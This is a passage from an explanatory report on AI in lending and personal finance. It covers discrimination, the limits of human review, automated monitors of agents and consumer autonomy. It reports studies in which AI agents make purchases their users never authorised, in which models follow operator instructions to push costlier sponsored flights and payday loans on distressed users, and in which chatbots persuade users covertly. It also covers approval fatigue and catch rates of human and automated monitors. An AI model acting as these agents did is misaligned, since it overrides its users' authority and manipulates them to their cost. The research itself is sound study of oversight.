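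Neither experiment measures what happens at an actual lender, and Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf chatbot to underwrite mortgages. But their results give lenders good reason to test any system that contains a language model, and to test it again after changing the instructions.

### Are human lenders any better?

People also discriminate, and they are less consistent than software. A loan officer who can consider an applicant's bereavement can also favour applicants who remind him of himself. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even when the same officer at the same bank handled both. Human judgement can also carry over into software. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary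 decisions by its staff.

The best evidence for automation comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, through which US lenders issued government-backed loans to small firms during the pandemic. NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021) found that Black-owned firms were least likely to get these loans from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgement had the most influence. They borrowed mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* that when traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. They attribute the rise to automation making small loans worthwhile and extending banks' geographic reach, as well as removing human bias. But lenders in this programme bore no credit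 risk, so the software only had to process applications, and the result is weak evidence about models that predict default.

Mortgages are a closer comparison, but the results are mixed. The working paper *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) found that online lenders did not discriminate in approvals and discriminated less than face-to-face lenders in pricing. The published version (2022) was less favourable to online lenders on price. Black and Latino borrowers paid more than equally risky white borrowers, and for mortgages backed by the government-sponsored housing companies, the gap was about as large at online lenders as elsewhere. It was smaller for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* likewise associates automated underwriting with smaller gaps in access but slightly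 larger gaps in cost.

Human bias may also explain less of today's inequality than people often assume. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* attributes most of the racial difference in refusals to observable risk factors such as credit scores and debt. Risk factors that the researchers couldn't observe directly explained at least some of the remaining gap of one or two percentage points. If bias plays such a small part, replacing loan officers with software would close little of the overall gap, because the software would use the same credit scores.

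On this evidence, automation is a clear improvement where personal discretion was keeping eligible people out, but we have much less reason to expect it to make prices fairer. These comparisons also concern conventional lending software, so they don't show whether the same holds for language models.

### Would it help if the software read an explanation?

A language model could at least read a letter from the bereaved woman, whereas a conventional scoring model cannot use one unless someone turns it into features. The language model could find the date of her father's death, match it to the missed payments and identify that she has paid on time ever since. Language models can also assess credit risk to some extent. Bowen and colleagues found that their baseline model's suggested interest rates tracked those of real lenders and helped to predict which borrowers would fall behind. But both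 they and Agarwal and colleagues gave the models application data rather than personal explanations, so their experiments don't show how well a model would weigh a letter.

The lender has to know whether the letter is true to use it properly. Suppose applicants with a genuine bereavement default 8% of the time and applicants who invent one default 30% of the time. If the lender cannot tell them apart, it makes money on the group only when at least 71% of the letters are genuine. Once applicants learn that such letters work, more of them will write one, and a chatbot can make any of them persuasive. The lender could ask for a death certificate, but the applicant would have to hand over more private information while grieving.

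The lender also has to know how much the explanation should change the prediction. The 8% in the example is made up. To estimate the real figure, a lender would need records of many past borrowers who had missed payments after a bereavement, and few lenders are likely to have labelled their files that way. Without such records, a language model's estimate would be a guess based on what people have written about grief and money.

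A letter may also reveal the writer's religion, family circumstances, education or first language, which gives the model more to misjudge. Models that react to a name or a neighbourhood may react to these details as well. Someone who writes fluently could get a better decision than someone in the same position who doesn't.

Handling all this well would improve only the model's prediction. Suppose the letter is true and lowers the woman's estimated risk from 20% to 16%. The lender would still expect to lose £12 on her loan, and the software would still reject her application. A sympathetic loan officer with some discretion might lend her the money anyway. The software would approve the loan only if the lender had decided in advance to accept a loss of that size for someone in her position.

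## Does having a person check the decision correct the mistakes?

A human check corrects some mistakes, but usually fewer than the people who rely on it expect. In experiments, reviewers accept many wrong outputs and reject many right ones, and their confidence is a poor indicator of their accuracy. They are most likely to catch mistakes when they have information the software lacks, and least likely when they review a long run of requests that are nearly all harmless.

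### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a loan officer reviews the software's decision to refuse the bereaved woman's application before the lender notifies her. To improve on that decision, he needs a fact the software lacked, such as the date of her father's death, and enough time to find it and work out what it means.

To correct a mistaken refusal, a loan officer also needs the authority to approve the loan and no reason to fear using it. If he overrules the software and the applicant defaults, the lender's records will show a bad loan with his name on it, but if he upholds the refusal of someone who would have repaid, the mistake won't be recorded. If his manager judges him by those records, his safest choice is to agree with every refusal, however much formal authority he has.

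The research institute HIIG concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. That is plausible, but a case study can't show how often loan officers are right when they override the system.

Giving reviewers more information doesn't guarantee a better review. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype that shows a reviewer an applicant's probability of default, the features that raised or lowered it, and the relevant passages of the lending policy. Tiwari tested the system's components and found, for instance, that the best search method put the right policy passage first for 26 of 28 test questions. The evaluation doesn't measure whether reviewers make better decisions with the system than without it. Han argues that approval becomes "performative" when nobody can follow how an agent reached its decision, because the reviewer then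 has nothing to check.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, which leads people to overrule advice that is better than their own judgement. A reviewer can show both, and overruling good advice can cancel out the benefit of catching the machine's mistakes.

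When software is mostly right, a reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if she overturns very few of its correct decisions. Suppose software decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. If a reviewer corrects 40 of those mistakes but also overturns 6% of the 900 correct decisions, she adds 54 new mistakes, and the total rises from 100 to 114.

An older experiment found that people are not selective in this way. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 732 Americans, recruited online, to estimate the chance that real borrowers had defaulted. Each participant judged 40 loans. The researchers scored every estimate from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the outcome, and paid more for better estimates.

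| Who made the estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.757 |
| People shown the model's prediction | 0.802 |
| People who judged first, then saw the prediction and could revise | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.823 |

Participants made more accurate predictions with the model's help than without it, but they did not improve on the model's own predictions. About 26% of the loans had defaulted, so answering "30%" every time would have scored about 0.806, slightly better than the participants who saw the model's prediction from the start. Participants couldn't tell how accurate the model was on the loans they saw, and those who felt more confident did no better. Explaining which facts had influenced the prediction did not improve their accuracy.

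Telling participants how each loan had turned out made them less accurate than showing them only the prediction. After the first result, many switched to estimates of 0% or 100%, apparently because each loan had either defaulted or not. Loan officers have the same difficulty learning from experience, since the outcome of a single loan doesn't reliably show whether it was sensible to make it.

These participants were not loan officers, and the borrower descriptions they read contained the same seven facts the model used. The experiment therefore tests whether people can spot a model's errors using the same information. It doesn't test whether a loan officer could spot them by knowing something the model doesn't, such as that there was a funeral.

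*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment, for which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed a task. In the lending version, each applicant had received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and had chosen how much to return to the lender. The banking professionals then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on what one of their chosen applicants had returned.

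About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got it from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and did not follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

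The discriminatory advice still affected decisions. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared among those advised by the fair model and became a preference for men among those advised by the discriminatory one. Advice can therefore shift the overall pattern of decisions even when reviewers often ignore it, and a reviewer who remembers frequently overruling the software may not notice the shift. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

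In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right. Reviewers are unlikely to assume they should act on a customer's hardship, so a lender that wants them to would apparently have to tell them.

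### People supervising agents

An agent's mistake can be harder to find than a bad score, because it may lie in any of the many steps that led to a plausible result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) by having 36 people with at least basic programming skills each use a coding agent on six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement in the written brief. One task was close to a financial agent's work because the code had to total a member's charges while treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently.

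Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), even though the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at four or five out of five.

They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the code rather than finding the problem. But they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which would fit with reading and thinking.

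Beginners dealt with 17% of the defects and advanced programmers with 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true in finance, a customer who doesn't understand notice periods won't become a good supervisor of a savings agent just by using one for a year.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Participants also did better in the second half of the session, after seeing their results from the first. A loan default is less clear evidence of a reviewer's mistake than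 a defect in code.

People who approve an agent's actions one by one can also stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are safe and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

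In a more informative test, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the software site Hyrax, which reported Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with its own automatic check. Still, a decline is to be expected after people have approved 50 requests without incident.

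All this evidence about agents comes from programming. It may not apply to people supervising their own money, who may look harder at a request to send £10,000 than at a line of code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of the wider research on oversight is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, with little about how people oversee AI at work.

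### When an oversight rule protects the software

Many laws and policies respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a human reviewer. Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the loan experiment, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests they often can't do. The rules still reassure officials and the public, so a government agency may adopt a flawed system it would otherwise have rejected. When the system then makes a bad decision, blame falls on the employee who approved the decision instead of on the managers who bought the system or the company that built it.

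Lenders are also tempted to add human review instead of fixing a faulty model. Suppose a lender learns that its model is unreliable for recently bereaved people. It could repair the model or stop using it for those applicants. It could also leave the model unchanged and send its refusals to an officer who already has forty files waiting. This costs little and looks responsible, but it may change very few decisions.

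Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should be able to examine the agency's case and reject it. Green calls this institutional oversight. A private lender's customers have no such power, so a regulator would have to review the lender's case and be able to reject it.

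Green himself discusses a case that is good evidence against his argument. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate, and they overrode many of the scores that were wrong. Green also accepts that better designs may help reviewers. His experiment with Chen is a modest example, because people did better when they made their own estimate first. Removing a weak human check can make matters worse if the software stays. Bank of America replaced staff who compared locations and telephoned customers with a filter that wrongly rejected tens of thousands of fraud claims.

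Those investigators could find information beyond the filter's three indicators, while participants in the loan experiment had only the model's inputs. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. It suggests that Green is right about rules that merely require somebody to be present, but that informed reviewers with time to investigate are still worth having. A lender can produce the evidence he demands by slipping applications with known errors into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

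### The shortage of reviewers

Even good reviewers can't examine everything. Green said in the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to Hindi (2025) in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*.

The fraud detector described earlier flags 10,890 of a million payments. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 1,815 hours, roughly a full year's work for one employee. If the bank handles a million payments every day, it needs about 240 people reviewing alerts for seven and a half hours a day. With 50 reviewers, it can either give about a fifth of the alerts the full ten minutes or give every alert about two minutes.

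In two minutes, a reviewer may be able to check the amount and the recipient but not contact the customer. The work is also discouraging, because about 11 of every 12 alerts concern a legitimate payment. A reviewer who cleared every alert without looking would be right 92% of the time but would miss every fraud.

A bank can reduce its staff's checking work by asking customers to confirm most suspicious payments by text and reserving staff for cases where it might freeze an account. This moves some of the checking to customers, who know whether they made the payment. It doesn't work for loan refusals, since an applicant can't confirm that she will repay. For those decisions, the lender has to pay officers to review refusals, accept unreviewed ones, or use the model less often.

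### When should an agent have to ask?

Customers have limited attention too, so an agent that asks about everything will waste most of it. A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's proposed action is a mistake, *d* the chance that the person catches the mistake if asked, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of asking, including the person's time and the delay. Asking is worthwhile when

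*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that 1% of the agent's actions are mistakes and that asking costs the equivalent of £0.50. If the customer catches half the mistakes, the agent should ask whenever the possible loss is more than £100. If habit reduces the catch rate to 10%, the limit rises to £500. The catch rates from Anthropic's test would give these results:

| Chance that the person catches a mistake | Ask when the possible loss exceeds |
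|---|---|
| 50% | £100 |
| 17% (early in a session) | £294 |
| 10% | £500 |
| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | £1,000 |

A higher limit means only that asking an inattentive person gives little protection. The loss is no more acceptable, so large losses need some other safeguard, such as a delay before the money leaves or a cap on what the agent can spend.

The catch rate also depends on the limit. A customer who chooses £100 because he expects to catch half the mistakes may receive so many requests that he soon catches only a tenth, and then £100 is too low. If he raises the limit to £500, he gets fewer requests and may check them more carefully again. The best limit is somewhere between the two, and he could find it only by trying different amounts.

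*L* is the amount the customer could lose, which can be far smaller than the amount the agent moves. If the agent puts £10,000 in an instant-access account that pays half a percentage point less than the best one, and the customer notices after a year, he has lost about £50. If it sends the £10,000 to a fraudster, he may lose all of it. A rule based on the size of the transfer would treat the two alike. A better rule would let the agent move money freely between the customer's own accounts but require his approval before it pays anyone new.

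The formula leaves out good actions that the customer wrongly refuses. If he refuses 2% of them, each worth £10 to him, every request costs about £0.20 more, and the limit rises from £100 to about £140. The formula also counts only the benefit of catching errors, but some customers will want to make the choice themselves even when the agent would have chosen well.

In the UK, Mills expects financial firms to sort actions into risk tiers by their value, their importance to the customer and how easily they can be reversed, with stronger controls for riskier actions. A firm could then require a person's approval before an action, have someone supervise while the agent works, or send only unusual cases to a person. The joint paper from the UK regulators in the DRCF, which is not a statement of policy, calls for clear thresholds at which an agent must seek approval, for example when it would need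 payment details. Permissions could also restrict which data the agent may use.

Mills's tiers are closer to the formula, because value and reversibility largely determine *L*. The regulators' payment trigger is easier to build, because software can detect a request for card details more reliably than it can estimate a loss. But it would miss an agent cancelling a customer's home insurance, which requires no payment and could cost far more than most purchases. Neither document gives an amount. The DRCF suggests that well-chosen permissions could reduce "consent fatigue", in which users tired of reading requests agree automatically.

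In firm-side systems, the party that decides when to ask for human review usually doesn't bear the whole loss from a mistake. A lender pays for the officer's ten minutes, but the applicant bears much of the harm from a wrongful refusal. If the lender counts only its own losses as *L*, it will review too few refusals.

### Software that checks software

Industry respondents told the DRCF that they could not practically monitor every step in a decision involving several agents, and suggested focusing on outputs and outcomes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, so someone has to supervise agents while they run. If both are right, people need help supervising agents, and the most obvious source is another AI system.

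Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and let 116 through. Its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. The comparison clearly favours software for this kind of task, even allowing for Anthropic testing its own product. If the check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

With a good automatic check, fewer actions are worth showing to a person. If the check removed 89% of the mistakes in the savings example, the chance of an error in any remaining action would fall from 1% to about 0.11%. If the customer caught half of the remaining errors, it would be worth showing him only actions that could lose him more than about £900. He might well catch fewer than half, because the mistakes that get past the software are likely to be the subtle ones. The software may also miss the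 same kinds of mistakes that the agent makes, especially if both run on the same underlying model. Mills warns that reliance on similar models could produce shared failures across the financial system.

Recognising a dangerous command is easier than recognising a bad financial choice. Deleting somebody's files is nearly always wrong, but locking up savings for two years may suit one customer and ruin another's plans. A monitor can't tell which unless someone has told it what the customer wants. Some researchers therefore want monitors to flag decisions for a person to review instead of making the final judgement themselves. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can identify consequential choices that an agent didn't show the user, such as an assumption that filled a gap in its instructions. The monitor must also locate the evidence so that the user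 can verify it. The DRCF similarly imagines "transparency agents" that keep an audit trail of dealings between other agents.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) argues that human involvement helps only if people can find unwanted behaviour and respond to it effectively. They may find it more easily in a plan than in a stream of small actions. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those users must have changed their minds rather than found errors, but the rejections suggest that people read plans before answering. A saver might likewise be better protected by spending ten minutes on the agent's standing rules, such as which banks it may use and how much money it must keep readily available, than by approving each transfer.

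## Does letting an AI handle money reduce a person's autonomy?

Handing a financial task to an AI may reduce a person's autonomy or increase it, depending in large part on whether the AI pursues that person's own aims. In experiments, shops and suppliers have often steered agents away from their users' aims, even when the agents read only accurate information.

### What philosophers mean by autonomy

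In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. A gambler, for example, may want to place a bet and also wish that this desire did not move him. Gerald Dworkin built on this idea in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), defining autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or try to change them in light of deeper values. On this view, a gambler who tells an AI agent to block his payments to bookmakers becomes more autonomous, even though he has fewer options.

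Skillful enough influence could change a person's deeper values too, so John Christman looked at how a desire arose. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asked whether the person would have resisted that process if they had paid attention to it. Joseph Raz added external conditions in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). For Raz, an autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Coercion removes options, whereas manipulation leaves them in place but distorts how the person chooses between them.

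Dworkin also thought autonomy applied to long stretches of a life. By that standard, an agent that shapes 30 years of pension saving matters far more than one that buys the wrong toothpaste.

### The case for delegating

Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that the Sirens could not lure him onto the rocks. He gave up control for a while to get what he wanted overall. The man with the savings agent can argue that he is doing something similar. He wants the best rate and doesn't want to spend his evenings looking for it, and both preferences are his own.

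People who handle their own money often never get round to making decisions about it. Mills reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, that 30% have life insurance or income protection, and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. One extra percentage point of interest on that money would be worth £3 billion a year, although banks might change their rates if agents moved it all at once. Some of these savers surely know their rate and don't care. But a woman who means to switch accounts every January and never does is not managing her money according to her own values. An agent that switched for her would bring her finances closer to those values.

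People already delegate financial decisions to human advisers, and few would call that giving up their autonomy. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that human advice is often costly and can suffer from low quality, conflicts of interest and misconduct. An AI agent can improve on human advice even if it is imperfect.

Automatic pension enrolment goes further, because the employee never asked for it. UK employers put most staff into a workplace pension unless they opt out. Defenders say this respects autonomy because leaving is easy. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied a large US company and found that automatic enrolment greatly increased participation. Many employees also kept the company's default contribution rate and fund, a combination few had chosen before automatic enrolment. An AI agent acting on instructions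 more plausibly carries out its user's wishes. But people tend to leave settings alone, so whoever chooses an agent's defaults will make many of its users' decisions.

AI financial advice can be good. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for help with spending and investing, gave the requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated the lives of people who followed its answers every year. Nearly all of these simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and they held diversified funds instead of a few favourite shares. Both results are closer to standard economic theory than the respondents' own behaviour was. The advice on shocks was worse, as GPT-5.2 recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even to people with enough savings to avoid them.

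The advice also varied with the user's gender. Simulated wealth at 60 was around 5% higher when requests came from men. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third appeared when the researchers changed only the stated gender. A woman may therefore get a more cautious plan than she asked for.

The case is weaker for picking shares. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) found that language models recommended undiversified portfolios, mainly of companies in the news, and that these portfolios earned no statistically significant abnormal returns.

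### How delegation can hollow out a choice

Critics of delegation can accept all this and still worry that a person could agree at every stage and end up with finances arranged by the agent's supplier, or by a shop that has learned how agents choose. Asking whether she endorses the result may not reveal the problem, because she would judge it using comparisons the agent gave her.

One way this can happen is action bundling, in which an agent runs together steps that a consumer would normally decide separately. Suppose a woman tells an agent to get her travel insurance for a holiday in Spain for less than £60. A minute later it has bought a policy for £54. That one purchase contains at least six agreements:

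| What the agent did | What she agreed to | Why she might have chosen differently |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cover | No payment if she cancels | Her mother is ill and she may have to cancel |
| Chose the excess | Paying the first £250 of any claim | She would pay £5 more for a lower excess |
| Answered the health questions | A statement that she has no medical conditions | She takes tablets for high blood pressure, and a wrong answer could cost her a claim |
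| Accepted the terms | An exclusion for accidents on hired scooters | She plans to hire one |
| Left a ticked box alone | Automatic renewal next year | She rarely travels |
| Paid | £54 from her current account | Her rent leaves the same account tomorrow |

Her only limit was the price, and the agent kept to it. The DRCF warns that users may struggle to follow an agent that compares products, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously, though it presents this as a possibility rather than a finding. People also run these decisions together when they buy for themselves. Few read an insurer's terms, and a tired person on a comparison site could easily make several of the same mistakes. An agent that asked about her health and her mother would leave her with more control than the website did. She loses control when the agent, without telling her, decides things she would have wanted to decide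 herself.

Agents seem to do this often. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) wrote 270 cases in which an agent could buy clothes or book a hotel. Fifteen people each judged some or all of the cases, saying whether the agent should leave the item, ask first or buy. Even for refundable, normally priced clothes or hotels that suited the customer, 37 of 63 answers were against buying without asking.

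The researchers then gave the cases to 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told them the user didn't want to be interrupted unless necessary. Depending on the model, they bought the item in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person had not authorised the purchase. Giving the models a written summary of that person's limits reduced this to between 11% and 48%. The models almost never exceeded a stated budget, but in the main tests they usually bought items that the case described as a poor match for the user's taste. The travel insurance would fit this pattern, since the AI kept to the price limit but paid little attention to anything else. The percentages are a rough guide because the 15 people were playing the part of shoppers and often disagreed with one another.

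### Who the agent works for

An agent's owner can influence which products it shows and how it ranks them. Mills warns that control over these choices may become a major source of market power. In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, says that the agent does not work for the consumer. He is advising banks that fear losing customers to AI companies, but he concedes that a bank's own agent would lose customers' trust if it put the bank's revenue first.

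Advertising gives the owners of an AI system a reason to steer users. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that when OpenAI introduced advertisements in February 2026, users could avoid them by paying for a higher tier or accepting fewer free messages. This is not evidence that advertisers can change ChatGPT's answers.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when an operator wants them to favour its sponsors. They gave 12 models the role of assistant on a flight-booking site with sponsoring airlines, then had each help a user choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and an alternative on a similar schedule at $500 to $700. The ten openly available models recommended the more expensive flight in 47% of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so in 53%.

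In another test, the models were told to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans. The open models promoted them to people in financial distress in 96% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so every time.

Users could avoid most of the flight bias by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut the rates to 1% and zero. But they have to suspect a bias to think of asking. Maier and colleagues don't expect better-informed users or price-comparison sites to solve the payday-loan problem.

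An agent's owner can also steer users through the questions the agent asks. Suppose the owner earns commission on an instant-access account. The agent asks a saver whether she values instant access, and she truthfully says yes. It never asks her views on coal, which matter more to her, and it recommends the account that best fits her answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this mechanism in a synthetic test, which can show that it works but not how common it is. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that even an accurate and balanced answer can steer users, so it is hard to decide what an owner should have to disclose.

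### Agents in shops that steer them

An AI agent can serve its user badly even when its owner has no stake in the purchase, because the shop decides which products the agent sees first. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* to test what influenced the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed each model eight products in two rows and had it pick one. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each.

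All three models favoured the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller who moved up from the bottom row could roughly double the price without losing sales. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A customer with a standing instruction could have started receiving different products even though her own preferences had not changed.

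In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or contractors. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But every model tended to accept the first offer it received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' benefit, measured as the value of a fully satisfied request minus the price paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A market can therefore offer an adequate range of options, in Raz's sense, while a user whose agent chooses among them gets little benefit.

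Newer models do better, though not reliably. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of models on 52 tasks across nine imitation marketplaces. Each task had exactly one best product. One version of each marketplace was plain, and the other used eight common sales tactics, such as sponsored placement, urgent messages and costs that appear late, but stated no false facts. Agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time on the plain version and 17.3% of the time on the version with sales tactics. On a low reasoning setting, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 91% to 54%. More reasoning helped in a shop with about 70 products per task. In one with 2,112, the same model failed all 50 attempts because it never went past the first of 88 pages of results.

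The agents also applied priorities that users had not given them. When a request gave two preferences equal weight, such as a light laptop and a long battery life, GPT-5.6 Sol usually favoured whichever came first in the sentence. Li and colleagues reduced these failures with software that made the agent write down the user's aims before browsing and let it check its evidence before buying. The success rate in the large shop rose from zero to 80% with this software, but was 13% when they put similar advice in the prompt instead.

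This is a harsh test because it uses all eight tactics at once, but sponsored placement alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 100% to 63% in one marketplace. Many of the failed purchases still met the user's basic requirements. The three studies show that agents are easy to steer, but none compared them with human shoppers, whom the same tactics also influence and who might be just as easy to steer. The studies also did not test financial products, where the best choice is often harder to define.

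### Persuasion in conversation

An agent that talks to its user can also change what she wants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

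| How the participant chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Labels and a warning helped more people spot the promotion but did not significantly change what they chose. Disclosure alone may therefore protect people less than regulators hope.

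Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let them decide again, which comes close to Christman's test. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people stood by their choice, but perhaps because they liked the book rather than because they approved of how they had been persuaded. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average, whereas a pension that pays its seller a high commission might be worse than the alternatives.

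These chatbots had no access to participants' bank accounts. An agent that can see a missed payment could use it to decide when to try to influence someone, as well as what to say. Mills lists personalised manipulation among the risks of AI in finance, but gives no evidence that it is already happening in finance.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 US adults the same financial recommendations in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community. How safe the advice seemed depended more on its style than on the label naming its source.

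People tend to follow such advice only partway, however. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, both generated in 2024 from the same information, and could revise their own. 81% made changes, typically moving about halfway towards the advice. Adding a written rationale made no detectable difference.

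The final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the two recommendations did. Participants kept much of their own judgement, as defenders of delegation would hope. But the randomly assigned advice changed how much risk they took without detectably improving their return for that risk.

### Losing skill and attention

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people's mental and moral powers, like their muscles, improve only with use. A saver who hasn't compared accounts for ten years may not know what a good rate is, so she can't tell when her agent stops finding one. Watching the agent may not keep her in practice. Among the programmers described earlier, experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many hidden defects they caught.

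The DRCF suggests that agents could weaken digital skills and encourage people to trust the agents too much, but there is little direct evidence about money. By contrast, Choi and colleagues cite a study of employee savings plans in which automated investment advice led investors to pay more attention and trade more, although trading more is not always wise.

Some skills matter more to autonomy than others. Few people would miss filling in transfer forms, and someone who has never switched accounts has no skill at it to lose. Deciding whether to pay off a mortgage early or take a year away from work is different, because people partly discover what they value by making such choices. An agent that infers the answer from past spending relies on the user still wanting the same things.

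### Conditions for delegating without losing control

Delegating financial decisions to an AI is compatible with autonomy when the user understands the limits she has set, can easily end the arrangement, and has an agent that acts in her interests. A regulator or consumer group could test all three conditions without relying on the supplier's word.

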